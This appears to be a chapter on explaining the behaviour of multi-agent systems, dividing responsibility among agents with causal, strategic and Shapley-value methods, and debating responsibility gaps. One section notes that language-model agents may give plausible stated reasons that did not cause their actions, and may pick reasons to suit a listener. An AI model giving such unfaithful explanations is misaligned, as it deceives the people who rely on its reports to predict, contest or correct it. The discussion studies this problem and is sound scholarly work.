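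Agents that learn by trial and error may have no written plan to divide up. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2025), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, summarise what such agents do when each sees only its own surroundings. Suppose one robot puts out a fire and another clears a road, and then both help to lift a beam. Their software draws a box for each task, labels it with the robots that did it, and adds an arrow from each robot's task to its next one. It removes any arrow that repeats a longer path. In the resulting diagram, arrows lead from the fire and the road to the beam, but none connects the fire and the road because nobody knows which task ended first.

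The software can also answer questions by comparing many runs. For example, it might answer that the robots must put out the fire before they lift the beam, and that they *may* also need to clear the road first. "May" means that the software can't determine the order of that task from the records.

The alternative is to show each robot's behaviour separately, which can mislead. Suppose two robots behave in three ways:

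| How often | First robot | Second robot |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of runs | Clears the road | Fights the fire |
| 30% of runs | Fights the fire | Clears the road |
| 30% of runs | Carries supplies | Clears the road |

Clearing the road is the most common task for both the first robot and the second, but they never do it together. Someone who sees their two summaries side by side might conclude that they usually do.

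Boggess and colleagues converted their diagrams into a joint summary, made up of a table and a list of rules, and compared it with separate summaries shown side by side. Twenty people used both and answered six questions with each, such as whether one task always has to come before another. On average, they answered 4.25 questions correctly with the joint summary and 3.1 with the separate ones. But they rated the joint summary significantly higher on only one of seven qualities, completeness, so people may not notice which summary helps them more.

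In a second study, 21 people used the answers to questions to predict what the robots would do. They again did significantly better with the joint method, and took no longer despite the extra "may" conditions. This is stronger evidence than ratings of trust, because the participants had to make correct predictions. However, they were mostly young people recruited through university mailing lists, and some questions involved only four robots and four tasks. In computer tests on a larger warehouse problem, the explanation contained 153 conditions, all uncertain, which few people could use effectively.

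### Explanations within a team

The participants in these studies judged systems as outside observers, but members of a team also have to act on what an agent discloses. Verhagen found that, in simulated tasks, the effect of an agent's transparency and explanations depended on how much the person and the agent relied on each other. An explanation that helps a person and an agent lift an object together might only distract someone who is searching another building.

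He designed a robot for firefighters that suggests places to go, explains its suggestions and drives there itself. The robot is meant to help when smoke makes it hard for an operator to steer by camera. He found that the system still needed better software and that its users needed training.

Disclosure can also affect trust in unexpected ways. Woodgate and colleagues cite an experiment with mixed teams in which revealing the agents' strategies increased people's trust in selfish agents but reduced their trust in agents that always cooperated.

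### Whether the stated reason is the real cause

An agent may give a convincing reason that had nothing to do with its decision. The risk depends on how the explanation was made. Winikoff's software takes its reasons from the same tree that controls the agent, and Kasenberg's robot cites the rules it used to choose, so those reasons are real causes if the software works correctly. The diagrams of learned behaviour are less faithful. Boggess and colleagues proved that a diagram preserves the order of each agent's tasks in the recorded run, but that order doesn't show why the agent followed it. For example, a robot may always put out the fire before it lifts the beam because the fire is on the way.

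A language-model agent explains an action by generating more text, and nothing guarantees that this text describes what led to the action. Because these models learn to predict the next piece of text, Montese (2026) asks in *Explaining Agent Intentions* whether reliable explanations of such agents are always possible, but leaves the question open.

Her own approach infers an agent's purpose from its behaviour instead of asking for it. The software records how often a car moves from one situation to another, calculates the probability that it will do something desirable, such as stopping for a pedestrian, and treats a high probability as an intention. But a car stuck in a traffic jam is also very likely to stop, whatever it is trying to do. Montese therefore wants to compare the actual probability with the highest the car could achieve if it chose every action to reach that goal. This would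 help to distinguish the car's intentions from the effects of its surroundings.

Agents can also be wrong about the rules they follow. In *NormGym* (2026), language-model agents had to work out social norms by interacting with others and state what they believed the norm was. Claude Opus 5 correctly identified the main rule of one queue, but added two restrictions that did not exist. This differs from hiding the real cause of a decision, because the model may have sincerely followed its mistaken version of the rule. Its statement could therefore describe its own behaviour accurately even though it misstated the norm.

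One reply to the objection is to test stated reasons. Suppose an orchestrator postpones a visit to a village until the next day, and its stated reason is a fuel shortage. Engineers can rerun the situation many times with plenty of fuel. If the orchestrator still postpones the visit just as often, the shortage probably wasn't the deciding reason. The test is not conclusive, because a second reason, such as a storm, might have been enough on its own. But it provides evidence that does not depend on the orchestrator's account.

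A second reply is that people sometimes want to know whether a decision was justified, whatever caused it. Woodgate and colleagues distinguish why a system made a decision from whether good reasons can be given for it. If the hospital urgently needed the food, sending it there first was right even if the software did so by accident. This reply is limited because software that does the right thing by accident may not do it next time. For language-model agents, an explanation should be treated as a claim to check, especially since people in the study of agent traces accepted wrong answers when the process looked reasonable.

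### When openness between agents does harm

In the shelter case, the drones needed to know more about each other's plans. But giving agents more information can make the group worse off. Woodgate and colleagues cite traffic research by Arnott, de Palma and Lindsey, who found that if every driver in a queue learns of another road, they may all switch to it and increase everyone's delay. Telling only some of them can leave everyone better off, though the informed drivers gain most.

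Suppose 100 supply trucks use a main road that takes 20 minutes plus 0.4 minutes for each truck on it, so the journey takes an hour. A hill track takes 20 minutes plus one minute per truck.

| Who learns of the track | Journey by main road | Journey by track |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 60 minutes | – |
| 20 drivers, who all take it | 52 minutes | 40 minutes |
| All 100 drivers, who all take it | – | 120 minutes |

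The result in the last row depends on the drivers not anticipating each other. If they did, about 29 would take the track and everyone would arrive in roughly 49 minutes. The harm in this example therefore comes from telling agents about an opportunity without telling them who else will use it. But the mathematician Dietrich Braess showed in 1968 that on some road networks, a new link slows everyone down even when all drivers know the traffic and choose their own best route.

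Other harms arise because agents have different interests. In simulations that Woodgate and colleagues cite, agents who could see which group others belonged to tended to cooperate with their own group and exploit the rest. A negotiating agent may do worse if it reveals what it would accept, as with the seller of the used car. Sharing less can also improve relations between agents. In *Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience* (2024), simulated agents explained why they had broken a norm. Those that shared only the reasons that fitted their own and the other agents' values resolved conflicts better and had a better social experience than those that shared everything. But an agent that chooses its reasons to suit the listener may leave out the main reason for what it did.

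None of this is a good reason to hide information from the people in charge. Designers can decide separately what agents tell each other and what they tell people. A relief agency might tell only 20 trucks about the track while its operators see every route and the reason for each assignment. The agency would then have to decide which drivers get the faster journey, and those left on the main road could reasonably ask for an explanation.

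### Predicting, contesting and correcting

An explanation should help people do something they could not do before. An operator may need to predict what the agents will do next, a resident to contest a decision, and an engineer to correct the system. If drones are delivering food to two shelters, a better explanation is that every drone flies to the shelter with the lower stock in the latest report, without knowing where the others are going. Saying only that shelter A had less food is of little use for any of these purposes.

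With this explanation, the operator can predict that all ten drones will go to the same shelter again tomorrow. An agency could test the explanation by asking operators to make such predictions, as Boggess and colleagues did.

To contest the decision, the people in shelter B need to know that another plan would have fed everyone. A contrastive explanation could show this by comparing the chosen plan with one required to deliver enough packs to B, under which A would still have had its 90. Success should be measured by whether people complain when they have good grounds and accept the decision when they don't, which a general fall in complaints doesn't show. Some evidence suggests that contrastive explanations can help people judge such cases. Winikoff cites a study of driverless cars in which they did not improve people's understanding compared with ordinary reasons, but did make people better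 at deciding who was accountable for a collision or near miss.

Correction demands the most from an explanation, because engineers have to know the real cause. If they believed that the drones had misread the stock report, they might install better sensors, and the drones would still all fly to one shelter. Once the engineers know that the drones ignore each other's destinations, they can make each drone reserve its delivery and rerun the evening in a simulator. Both shelters should then have at least 90 packs.

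## Measuring each agent's share of responsibility

After engineers learn why ten drones flew to the same shelter, someone may still ask how much of the shortage each drone's owner, the planner and the operator is responsible for. Researchers have proposed several ways to quantify these shares. The methods often give different results because some measure whether an agent caused an outcome, others whether it could have prevented it, and others whether it is to blame.

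### Causing, preventing and being to blame

Suppose two operators are each steering a drone through thick smoke and can't talk to each other. The drones meet head-on, and each operator can either climb or descend. Both climb, and the drones collide. Each operator caused the collision in the sense that it would not have happened if that operator had descended. But neither could have guaranteed avoiding it alone, because either choice would lead to a collision if the other operator made the same one. Together they could have guaranteed it, for instance by agreeing before take-off that eastbound drones climb and westbound ones descend. If neither operator had reason to expect another drone, neither is to blame.

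This case has the same structure as matching pennies, a simple game that Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, use to separate these ideas. They draw the agents' possible actions as a tree, which also records what each agent can observe at each step. They then define three kinds of responsibility for groups, where a group may have only one member:

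| Kind | What the group could do | Who has it in the smoke |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Avoid the outcome by acting differently while everyone else acted as they did | Each operator |
| Strategic | Guarantee, at some point in the actual events and with what it knew, that the outcome would not happen | Only the two together |
| Forward-looking | Guarantee from the start that the outcome will not happen | Only the two together |

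A group counts as responsible only if no smaller group within it would be enough, which excludes people who make no difference. The definitions also assume that members pool their knowledge, which is more realistic for a fleet in radio contact than for a group of strangers.

Baier and colleagues proved a link between forward-looking and backward-looking responsibility for agents that remember what they have seen and done. A group has forward-looking responsibility for an outcome if, however the outcome comes about, some of its members could have prevented it, and no smaller group has this property. An agency can therefore work out before a flight who will be able to prevent a collision.

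Blame also depends on knowledge, but writers disagree about how much. In *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games*, Naumov and Tao (2019) call a group blamable if the outcome happened and the group had a strategy to prevent it. This is close to what other authors call strategic responsibility. The definition does not require knowledge, so it is broader than the notion of blameworthiness introduced earlier.

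### Degrees of responsibility and blame

The usual test for a cause is whether the outcome would have happened without it. The test fails when there are more causes than necessary. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, no single vote made a difference, yet the votes clearly elected the candidate. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, therefore ask how much else would have to change before the outcome depended on a particular agent. If the agent is a cause, then

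degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (*k* + 1)

where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed. After an 11–0 vote, five other people would have to switch sides to make it 6–5, and only then would the sixth person's vote be decisive. Each voter's degree is therefore 1/6. After a 6–5 vote, nothing else has to change, so each of the six majority voters has a degree of 1. The five who voted for the loser have a degree of 0, because they did not cause the victory.

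These degrees measure how close each agent came to being decisive. They are not shares of a total, since the six majority voters' degrees add up to 6 and those of the eleven unanimous voters add up to almost 2. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) warns that the degrees do not behave like probabilities either.

To calculate an agent's degree of responsibility, an investigator needs a causal model, a list of variables and equations that describe how they affect each other. The choice of model can change the answer. In a well-known example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock gets there first. If the model includes only who threw, each has a degree of 1/2. If it also includes whose rock hit, Suzy's degree is 1 and Billy's is 0. But to get 1 for Suzy, the investigator has to imagine that she didn't throw and that Billy's perfectly aimed rock missed.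 If the investigator rules this out as unreasonable, Suzy's degree goes back to 1/2.

Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the degree of responsibility an agent should have expected, given what it believed before acting:

degree of blame = sum over all situations the agent thought possible of (probability of the situation × degree of responsibility in it)

Suppose ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner and only one has a live bullet, but nobody knows which one. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. But if each thinks there is a one in ten chance that the bullet is his, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

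The degree of blame depends on which beliefs the investigator uses. Suppose a doctor gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. The doctor's blame is 0 by the doctor's own beliefs, but high by the beliefs the doctor should have had, since the medical literature documents the danger and a test would have revealed the patient's blood pressure. Similarly, if the volunteer who approved the label "open field" thought that one label in a hundred might affect a food drop, the volunteer's degree of blame by that belief is at most 1/100. An agency could keep that figure low by telling its volunteers nothing, so the investigator should also ask what the agency ought to have told them.

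### Dividing a total with the Shapley value

If a repair bill is divided among agents, their shares must add up to the full amount. In 1953, the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a method for dividing the benefits of cooperation. If the agents join a group one at a time, each gets credit for what it adds to what the group can do. An agent's Shapley value is its average credit over all the orders in which the agents could join.

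*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) uses the Shapley value to divide a group's blame among its agents. The Shapley value is the only method that divides exactly the total blame, gives equal shares to agents who contribute equally, and never reduces an agent's share when that agent contributes more to every group.

Suppose two drones, A and B, are on course to collide. They will avoid the collision if the planning software warns them or if both brake. The software does not warn them, neither drone brakes, and they crash.

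Under Chockler and Halpern's method, the planner's degree of responsibility is 1, because a warning alone would have prevented the crash. Each drone's degree is 1/2, because its braking would have prevented the crash only if the other drone had braked too.

For the Shapley value, a group gets 1 if it could have prevented the crash and 0 if it could not. The three agents can join in six orders:

| Order of joining | Whose arrival makes prevention possible |
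|---|---|
| Planner, A, B | Planner |
| Planner, B, A | Planner |
| A, planner, B | Planner |
| B, planner, A | Planner |
| A, B, planner | Drone B |
| B, A, planner | Drone A |

The planner makes the difference in four of the six orders and each drone in one, so their shares are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. *Solving Cooperative Reliability Games* (2012) interprets such a share as the chance that an agent is critical to the result.

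The Shapley value is the better basis for dividing a bill. If the crash cost £90,000, the planner's owner would pay £60,000 and each drone's owner £15,000. Charging them by Chockler and Halpern's degrees would collect £180,000. Those degrees are more useful to an engineer deciding what to repair. The planner's degree of 1 means that a working planner alone would have prevented the crash. The drones' degree of 1/2 means that repairing one drone's brakes would have prevented it only if the other's were repaired too.

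The difference grows with the size of the fleet. If nine drones all had to brake, each would have a degree of 1/9 but a Shapley share of only 1/90, and the planner's share would be 9/10.

### Strategic responsibility

In the collision, it was obvious which groups could have prevented the crash. In other cases, people have the means to prevent harm but don't know how to use them. *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks* (Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who knows that some password opens a safe but doesn't know the password. *Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information* (Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues, 2019) holds a group responsible only if it had a strategy that its members knew enough to carry out. It then divides responsibility among individuals with the Shapley value.

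In the main example, four community leaders, North, East, West and South, each have a pill they can drop into a king's wine. North's contains 1 gram of poison and East's 3 grams. West's contains 3 grams of antidote and South's 5 grams. Four grams of either substance will kill the king, but each gram of one cancels a gram of the other. Everyone knows who has which pill. North and East go first, then West and South, and nobody sees what anyone else does. All four drop their pills. This leaves 4 grams of antidote in the wine, and the king dies.

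No leader acting alone could have been sure of saving the king, but South and West could have done it together. If West had dropped the pill and South had not, the wine would have been safe whatever North and East had done. South and North could also have saved him by both holding back their pills, as could South and East. North, East and West could have saved him without South. North and West could not have done so by themselves, because the right choice depended on what East and South did.

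South's share is 1/2 and the others' are 1/6 each. South's is the largest because South could have saved the king with the help of any one of the others. North and East have equal shares, although North's dose was one gram and East's was three, because the shares depend on the power to prevent the death rather than the size of the dose.

A second case comes from an old legal puzzle. A traveller is about to cross a desert. One enemy poisons the water in the traveller's canteen, and another later empties it. The traveller dies of thirst. In a causal analysis of the kind Chockler and Halpern proposed, the enemy who emptied the canteen has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the poisoner 0, because nobody drank the poison. The poisoner may still have a degree of blame of 1, because he was certain that the poison would kill. Under strategic responsibility, each enemy gets 1/2, because the two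 together could have guaranteed the traveller's survival but neither could have done so alone.

One can also argue that neither enemy is responsible if responsibility requires the death to depend on a single person's act, because, as Yazdanpanah and colleagues point out, the traveller would have died even if one of them had done nothing. The next section discusses whether some outcomes really leave nobody responsible. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) proves that, when everyone has perfect information, a group can rule out these responsibility gaps only by using a procedure that picks one member to decide.

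Software can fail in the same way. Suppose a labelling program puts a hospital's landing pad in the wrong place on the map, and a scheduling program then wrongly cancels the delivery. No parcel left the depot because of the cancellation, but if the engineers fix only the scheduling program, the next parcel will go to the wrong place. The engineers can explain what happened with the causal answer, but they also need the strategic one to decide what to repair.

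The two approaches also give different results for Suzy and Billy. Baier and colleagues object to holding only Suzy responsible. They argue that if two assassins shoot someone at the same moment without knowing of each other, courts and most people would hold both responsible, whichever bullet arrived first. They therefore treat Suzy and Billy equally, and strategic responsibility gives each 1/2. The objection is convincing about moral responsibility, but an investigator may still need to know which bullet killed the victim. Chockler and Halpern can also assign blame to the assassin whose bullet didn't kill the victim, because their degree of blame depends on what each assassin expected the shot to do.

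### The cost of computing shares

To calculate an exact Shapley value, a program generally has to consider every group that an agent could join. *Shapley Value Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that *n* agents can form about 2ⁿ groups. Ten agents can form 1,024 groups, and 30 agents can form about a billion. For David's swarm of 1,000 drones, the number of groups has 302 digits.

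Checking a single group can be difficult too. With Baier and colleagues' definitions, the time needed grows at a manageable rate with the size of the game tree. In the model behind the poisoned king, where agents can't tell some situations apart, no known method is fast in every case. With Chockler and Halpern's approach, deciding whether something is a cause is NP-complete when every variable has only two values. Even when the time grows at a manageable rate, checking can still be slow because the model itself can be enormous. For example, twenty drones with ten possible positions each can be arranged in 10²⁰ ways.

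Yazdanpanah and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are fair but do not scale. Two shortcuts reduce the computation. If many agents are interchangeable, they all have the same share, and a formula may replace the list of groups, as with the nine drones above. A program can also sample joining orders at random instead of checking them all. When each group either can or can't prevent the outcome, 10,000 random orders will usually give an agent's share to within one percentage point, which is accurate enough for a planner with a two-thirds share but useless for telling apart 1,000 drones whose average share is a tenth of a percentage point.

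### When outcomes are uncertain

The methods so far assume that a group either can or can't prevent an outcome, but some actions, such as braking on ice, only make it less likely. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) extends the Shapley value to such cases. In its example, two driverless cars approach a snowy junction. The first car has an 80% chance of stopping if it brakes, and the second has a 40% chance. They crash if neither stops.

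Suppose neither car brakes. Mu and Najib work out how likely a crash would have been if one or both of them had done everything possible to avoid it:

| Who fails to brake | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|
| Both cars | 100% |
| Only the first car | 60% |
| Only the second car | 20% |
| Neither car | 12% |

By not braking, the first car raises the risk by 48 percentage points if the second car brakes (from 12% to 60%) and by 80 points if it does not (from 20% to 100%). The average is 64 points, so the first car's share is 0.64. For the second car, the increases are 8 and 40 points, which gives a share of 0.24. The shares add up to 0.88. The remaining 0.12 is assigned to neither car, because that much risk came from the ice. If both cars had braked and crashed anyway, both shares would have been 0.

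The first car gets the larger share because its braking would have done more good. That seems right if the difference in grip is due to luck. But an owner who never fitted winter tyres would get a smaller share because their car was more dangerous. To avoid this, the model should include the earlier decision about tyres, just as a court considers a drunk driver's decision to drink.

Mu and Najib also show how cars could weigh their expected responsibility against a shorter journey when deciding whether to brake. Their method needs only moderate memory, but it has to go through every group.

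Gladyshev and colleagues also hold agents responsible for risks even when no harm follows, as the law already does with people who leave a gun within a child's reach. In their first example, a health adviser has a patient with a 60% chance of dying and can choose treatments that reduce this to 55%, 30% or 10%. In their second, a driverless car on a motorway has a 0.001% risk of an accident. It can keep its speed, speed up and raise the risk to 0.005%, or pull into a car park and reduce it to zero. The table compares four definitions of responsibility, using a risk limit of 20% for the patient and 0.001% for the car where a definition needs one.

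| The agent is responsible if | Adviser chooses the 55% treatment | Car keeps its speed | Car speeds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm happened and the agent knew how to rule it out | No | Only if there is an accident | Only if there is an accident |
| It exceeded a fixed limit that it could have kept to | Yes | No | Yes |
| It did not choose the lowest risk | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It increased the risk | No | No | Yes |

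None of these definitions suits every case. Under the first, the adviser is not responsible, because no treatment is certain to save the patient. If agents had to choose the lowest possible risk, every car on the motorway would be responsible, because parking would be safer. If agents were responsible only for increasing the risk, an adviser who ignored a far better treatment would not be responsible. Gladyshev and colleagues conclude that different settings need different definitions, and they see their main contribution as a logic that engineers can use to express and check all of them. A fixed limit on risk works well for the examples here, but somebody has to choose it, and they point out that laws against endangering people rarely specify a number.

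### Giving a second agent the power to correct a fault

Engineers can also use these numbers before anything goes wrong. Chockler and Halpern suggest measuring each component's responsibility for the system's success. A component has a degree of 1 if its failure alone would bring the system down. If three components are working and the system needs only one of them, each has a degree of 1/3.

The same reasoning applies to the three software agents in the Southampton agenda, of which only one can update a value. If the designers give a second agent the same power, those two each have a Shapley share of 1/2. The system becomes more robust, and no single agent controls the value. If each of the two misses one fault in 100 and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both miss only one fault in 10,000. The benefit is smaller if the agents tend to make the same mistakes, as the trading programs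 do.

Yazdanpanah and colleagues note that the second agent makes the system somewhat less efficient. The two agents also have to coordinate, or one may undo the other's correction.

An agent can be fully responsible for missing a fault even if another agent could also have corrected it. If either of two agents could have corrected the fault alone and both miss it, Chockler and Halpern's method gives each a degree of 1. The Shapley value instead divides a fixed total among the agents. Suppose the company that runs the planner in the collision adds a backup planner, which can also warn both drones, and all four agents fail. Each planner now has a share of 5/12 and each drone 1/12. The company's total share rises from 2/3 to 5/6, and its part of the £90,000 bill rises from £60,000 to £75,000.

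If a rule divided every bill this way, the company would pay more for a crash because it had installed a backup to prevent one. The company would still save money overall if the backup prevented most crashes. But a regulator who wants companies to install backups might prefer to fix each company's share in advance.

### Objections to numerical shares

An agent can have the power to prevent harm without having a duty to do so. If the backup planner were replaced by a villager with a radio who could have warned both drones, the villager's share would also be 5/12. Few people would accept that, since warning drones was the planner's job and the villager was a bystander. The best reply is to establish which agents had a duty before calculating anything, and to divide responsibility only among them. *Different Forms of Responsibility in Multiagent Systems* (Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues,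 2021) likewise distinguishes between agents that are responsible, blameworthy, accountable and sanctionable. A share of responsibility is then only one piece of evidence for deciding a penalty.

The numbers also leave out intentions. South put an antidote into the king's wine and may have been trying to save him, but would still get the largest share of responsibility for his death. Chockler and Halpern say that their definitions deliberately ignore intentions and alternative actions, both of which matter for moral judgement, and Mu and Najib do not claim to define moral responsibility either. At a 2024 seminar documented by Belle, Chockler and colleagues in *Trustworthiness and Responsibility in AI*, Sander Beckers presented a definition that requires an agent both to have caused the outcome and to have been aware of its possible moral consequences, and then extended it to measure degrees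 of responsibility. This would help South only if South had not realised that too much antidote could kill.

Another objection is that individual blame does not have to add up to a fixed total. If two assassins kill one person, each is fully guilty of the murder. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, however, requires individual blame to add up to the blame of the full group, though the same need not hold for a smaller group within it, such as some of the fishermen in its example. The objection is right about blame but does not apply to costs, because a court can sentence both assassins for the whole murder and still divide the funeral costs between them.

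An agent's measured share of responsibility is only as reliable as the model used to calculate it, and this is the hardest objection to answer. Belle and colleagues ask what is lost when regulators turn a vague rule into a precise quantity, and leave the question open. Modelling is harder still for language-model agents, because nobody can list everything such an agent might have written. Investigators can at least list the actions its tools allowed, such as sending a warning or cancelling a flight, and build the model from those.

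A model makes its assumptions visible, so people can test them. In the collision, the planner's share is 2/3 if both drones had to brake to avoid it, and 1/3 if one drone's braking would have been enough. An investigator who is unsure which is true should report both figures and measure the drones' braking distance.

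## Whether some outcomes leave nobody responsible

Any method of dividing responsibility assumes that someone is responsible. A responsibility gap is a harmful outcome for which it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible. Since 2004, philosophers have debated whether machines that learn create such gaps. If they do, people harmed by these machines may have nobody to blame, and perhaps nobody to question or ask for compensation.

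### The argument from learning machines

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) started from how people assign responsibility for ordinary machines. A manual describes what a machine does, so an operator who follows it can predict what the machine will do and accepts responsibility for using it. People who burn their house down while using a candle properly are responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles don't normally do that.

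Matthias argued that this arrangement breaks down when machines learn:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
2. Nobody can sufficiently predict or control what a machine does once it learns from its surroundings.
3. Therefore, nobody is responsible for what such a machine does.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift in an office tower that learns by trial and error where passengers are likely to be waiting. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. The error was not a defect either, since a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up such machines, so society would have to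 find a way to deal with the gap in responsibility.

The first premise is too strong if it means people must foresee the particular harm. Drunk drivers don't know whom they will hit, but they are responsible because they know the risk. The kind of harm was foreseeable in most of Matthias's cases too. In one, a robot dog learns to gallop because this saves battery power, and injures a child. Its maker may not have expected the galloping, but could have foreseen that a robot that changes how it walks might run into someone. The premise is more convincing when nobody had imagined that kind of harm, which is more likely with an agent that can use many different tools.

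The second premise is true of many single actions, but people can still control the limits within which a machine learns. The lift's manufacturer could add a rule that nobody waits more than five minutes. People also know roughly how often a machine fails. Matthias dismisses such knowledge in a footnote, because knowing that 97% of lifts work almost perfectly doesn't guarantee that a particular lift will. But people can be responsible without a guarantee. A surgeon who knows that an operation kills 3% of patients knows enough to be responsible for recommending it. Matthias's better reply is that people sometimes can't supervise a machine because it works too fast or has better information than they do. They can then only set limits in advance, which don't cover unforeseen problems.

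Even if both premises were true, someone would still have decided to install the lift. Matthias concedes in another footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning, but he treats this as separate from responsibility for the executive's wait. The two are separate, but the executive could still hold someone responsible. The gap is therefore limited to cases in which everyone took care, gave the necessary warnings and had good reason to accept the risk.

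Accidents for which nobody is responsible also happen without learning machines, though learning machines may make them more common. Matthias describes a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. The vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the cost.

Matthias has since emphasised power more. He told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple. In that case, the problem may be that someone is responsible but the victims cannot reach them.

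### Four kinds of gap

Matthias was mainly concerned with blame. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that he described only one of at least four gaps. The table applies their distinctions to the relief operation.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for the harm | A parcel injures a resident, and everyone involved has a good excuse |
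| Moral accountability | People who can explain their actions and reasons to each other | A planner cannot tell a colleague why the software chose that field |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain their decisions to the public | A government agency uses routing software whose maker keeps its workings secret |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm, and are able and willing to fulfil it | Engineers work only on faster deliveries and assume that safety is someone else's job |

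One gap can exist without the others. If an operator deliberately drops a parcel on someone's house, there is no culpability gap, even if nobody can explain how the software chose the route. An agency may also be able to explain an accident fully and show that nobody was to blame.

Responsibility gaps have different causes, many of them unrelated to machine learning. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's research on American welfare systems, in which private contractors were unable or unwilling to explain their software's mistakes. Simple software can create the same problem if a contract lets its maker keep it secret.

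A remedy for one gap may therefore leave another open. Software that explains its decisions helps a planner explain them to a colleague, but it doesn't oblige the agency to explain them to the public. A law that makes manufacturers pay for all damage would compensate victims, but engineers might still not see safety as part of their job. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call undue faith in such remedies "solutionism". They propose designing the whole system, including its organisations, for meaningful human control.

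The active responsibility gap is the only one of the four that concerns the future. An agency can close it before anyone is hurt, for instance by making a named engineer responsible for landing safety and giving that person the time and authority to do the job.

### Many hands

Large organisations had similar problems long before learning machines. Political theorists use the term "the problem of many hands" for cases where so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. The parcel that landed in floodwater is an example, because people and software both contributed to the drop at several stages.

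Several problems can look like a responsibility gap in such a case. In their 2021 paper, Yazdanpanah and colleagues use the term "responsibility void" when a group is clearly responsible but each member's share is unclear. Their example is the poisoned and emptied canteen. No machine was involved, and few people would say that nobody was responsible for the death. The question is how to divide responsibility, so the methods in the previous section can help.

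Investigators may also lack the evidence to find those responsible. Solozobov (2026) argues in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* that when agents pass parts of a task to each other, the decision and the evidence about it are scattered. He bases this on an analysis of how such systems work, not on measurements of real ones. If he is right, some apparent responsibility gaps are really gaps in the records. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) goes further, calling the current concept of a responsibility gap defective and proposing to replace it with two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

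A true gap in responsibility remains only if investigators have the full story and still find nobody at fault. Even then, they should look at who organised the work. The volunteer and the planners may each have done their jobs properly, but someone at the agency should have checked that a label based on an old photograph was safe to use for a food drop. If managers had a duty to check this and neglected it, they are responsible.

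This answer is less convincing when nobody organises the whole system, as in the mountain pass, where nobody had authority over both fleets of drones. If the two agencies knew about each other, they should have agreed on rules for the airspace. If neither had any reason to expect the other, nobody may be responsible for the first blockage, but both agencies are responsible for preventing the next one.

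### Blame that falls on the wrong person

People may also respond to an apparent gap in responsibility by blaming whoever was closest to the outcome. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares that person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A "moral crumple zone" instead protects the technological system at the expense of its human operator.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. After a fault in the cooling system, the reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Workers had mistakenly left other valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators could not see the water level directly and had to infer it from another tank. Because that tank remained full, they thought there was too much water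 and turned off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the reactor's uranium core melted.

Newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission found problems throughout the system, but wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. But the plant's designers had decided what the operators could see, and its managers had ignored repeated trouble with blocked filters and cut corners on testing valves. Though they were not in the control room, the designers and managers had at least as much influence on the outcome as the operators did.

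Elish sees the same danger in automated driving. In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and the safety driver faced possible manslaughter charges. The driver had little to do but supervise until an emergency, and so was poorly prepared to take over. Elish's work shows how blame can shift to operators, but she analysed only a few well-known accidents, so it doesn't establish how often this happens.

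In the relief operation, the operator who changed the route is the most likely scapegoat, because changing it was the last human decision before the drop. Investigators can guard against this by asking what each person could see and change at the time. If they blame the operator, the agency may also miss the real problem and keep using old photographs.

### Whether gaps matter

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, accepts that gaps might exist but doubts that they are a serious problem. He imagines an engineer who builds an autonomous vehicle whose behaviour she cannot predict. She sends it out without trying to identify or reduce the risks, and it injures bystanders. The vehicle's autonomy does not excuse her, because she was careless. She would be even more to blame if she had known that the risk was high or had wanted to hurt someone.

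Königs concludes that responsibility gaps can arise only when nobody acted carelessly or maliciously. He challenges those who worry about gaps to describe conduct that would be blameworthy with an ordinary machine but blameless with an autonomous one. Until they do, it is unclear when gaps occur.

Königs's conclusion also answers a common worry, shared by Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, that responsibility gaps will make engineers and companies less careful. Careless people would still face blame, compensation claims and punishment, so they would still have a reason to take care. Königs adds that it may be fair to make people pay for damage even when they are not to blame. For example, a relief agency could pay for a roof that its drone damaged in a freak gust, and the owner would not have to prove that anyone was at fault.

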